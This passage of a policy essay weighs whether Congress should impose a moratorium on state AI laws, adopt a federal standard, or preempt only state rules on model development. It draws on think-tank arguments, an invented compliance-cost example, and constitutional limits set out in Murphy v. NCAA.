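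This answer is strong where the harm is familiar and the victim can see it. A person who loses money to a scammer with a cloned voice can report a fraud, and how the scammer made the voice makes little difference to the prosecutor. The answer is much weaker where the main problem is a lack of information. General fraud law doesn't make a developer publish a safety framework. Some conservatives also reject this answer. An article in The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, argues that governance fails when laws can't name a technology and address its specific risks, and mentions children's safety, creators' rights and workers.

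The International Center for Law & Economics defends a period without new rules by comparing AI with commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress restricted new safety regulations on private space companies so that the industry could develop first. But that law mainly limited federal rules protecting the people on board, who had to be told of the risks and consent to them. Regulators could still protect people on the ground. A job applicant screened by an employer's AI is more like someone on the ground, since the applicant usually didn't choose the software.

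### Three different federal policies

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three policies as one. Congress could impose a moratorium on state AI laws without setting a federal standard, replace state laws with a federal standard, or preempt only state laws on how companies develop models.

A bare moratorium saves companies the most. In the invented example, the firm would save all $500,000, including the $50,000 it would have spent under a single set of rules. But that $50,000 has nothing to do with differences between states, so the patchwork argument can't justify saving it. Supporters need a separate argument that the rules themselves do more harm than good, or that a delay would lead to better ones. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) makes the second argument, that a pause would give Congress time to develop a national framework. The risk is that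 companies already free of state rules would have less reason to accept a federal one.

A bare moratorium could also face a constitutional challenge. The Carnegie Endowment points out that in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply order states not to pass a law. To preempt state law, a federal statute has to regulate private people or companies, which it can do by giving them a right. Supporters could answer that a moratorium gives companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, much as airline deregulation in 1978 let airlines set fares without state interference, a comparison the Institute for Law & AI discusses. But the federal government kept regulating airline safety, while the 2025 moratorium came with no federal safety rules for AI.

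With a federal standard, the firm in the example would pay about $50,000 if Congress copied the first state's rules. Different rules could cost it more or less. A federal standard removes the patchwork and keeps some protection, so its value depends almost entirely on what it requires. Huddleston wants a light-touch framework and warns against preemption that gives federal agencies unchecked power. Huddleston also prefers legislation to an executive order, which the next president can revoke. Londono likewise hopes for light-touch federal regulation that addresses core concerns. Weinberg would have Congress set only a minimum and let states go further, which would guarantee some protection everywhere but leave much of the patchwork in place.

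The argument about spillovers most directly supports preempting only laws on model development. Frazier and Thierer single out state rules on frontier models as a target, and Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* supports a moratorium on state laws about model design and performance. Under a16z's version, Congress would govern the national AI market and states would police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. A startup selling hiring software might save little, because it would still face each state's rules on hiring. The few companies that build frontier models would probably save the most, though they are also best able to pay for compliance.

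If Congress displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws without replacing them, nobody would have to report the incidents those laws cover, unless another law required it. The Lawfare reply to Ball, Rozenshtein and Frazier accepts that uniform federal rules are usually better, but argues that it was a mistake to insist on them for AI safety in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment calls universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" and suggests that Congress begin with national security risks. It also considers federal transparency rules, though it thinks state experiments with transparency may be valuable in the near term.

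Mittelsteadt's testimony fits a federal standard better than a bare moratorium, though this too is an inference. He contrasts fragmented rules with "a unified national approach", and his consumer in Fall River needs one reliable label. A moratorium would have removed the conflicting labels without providing a better one. His worry about security tools and driverless cars is different, because a federal rule that was too strict could also keep them from people. To meet both concerns, Congress would have to write a consistent and fairly light standard, which is close to what Huddleston and Londono want.
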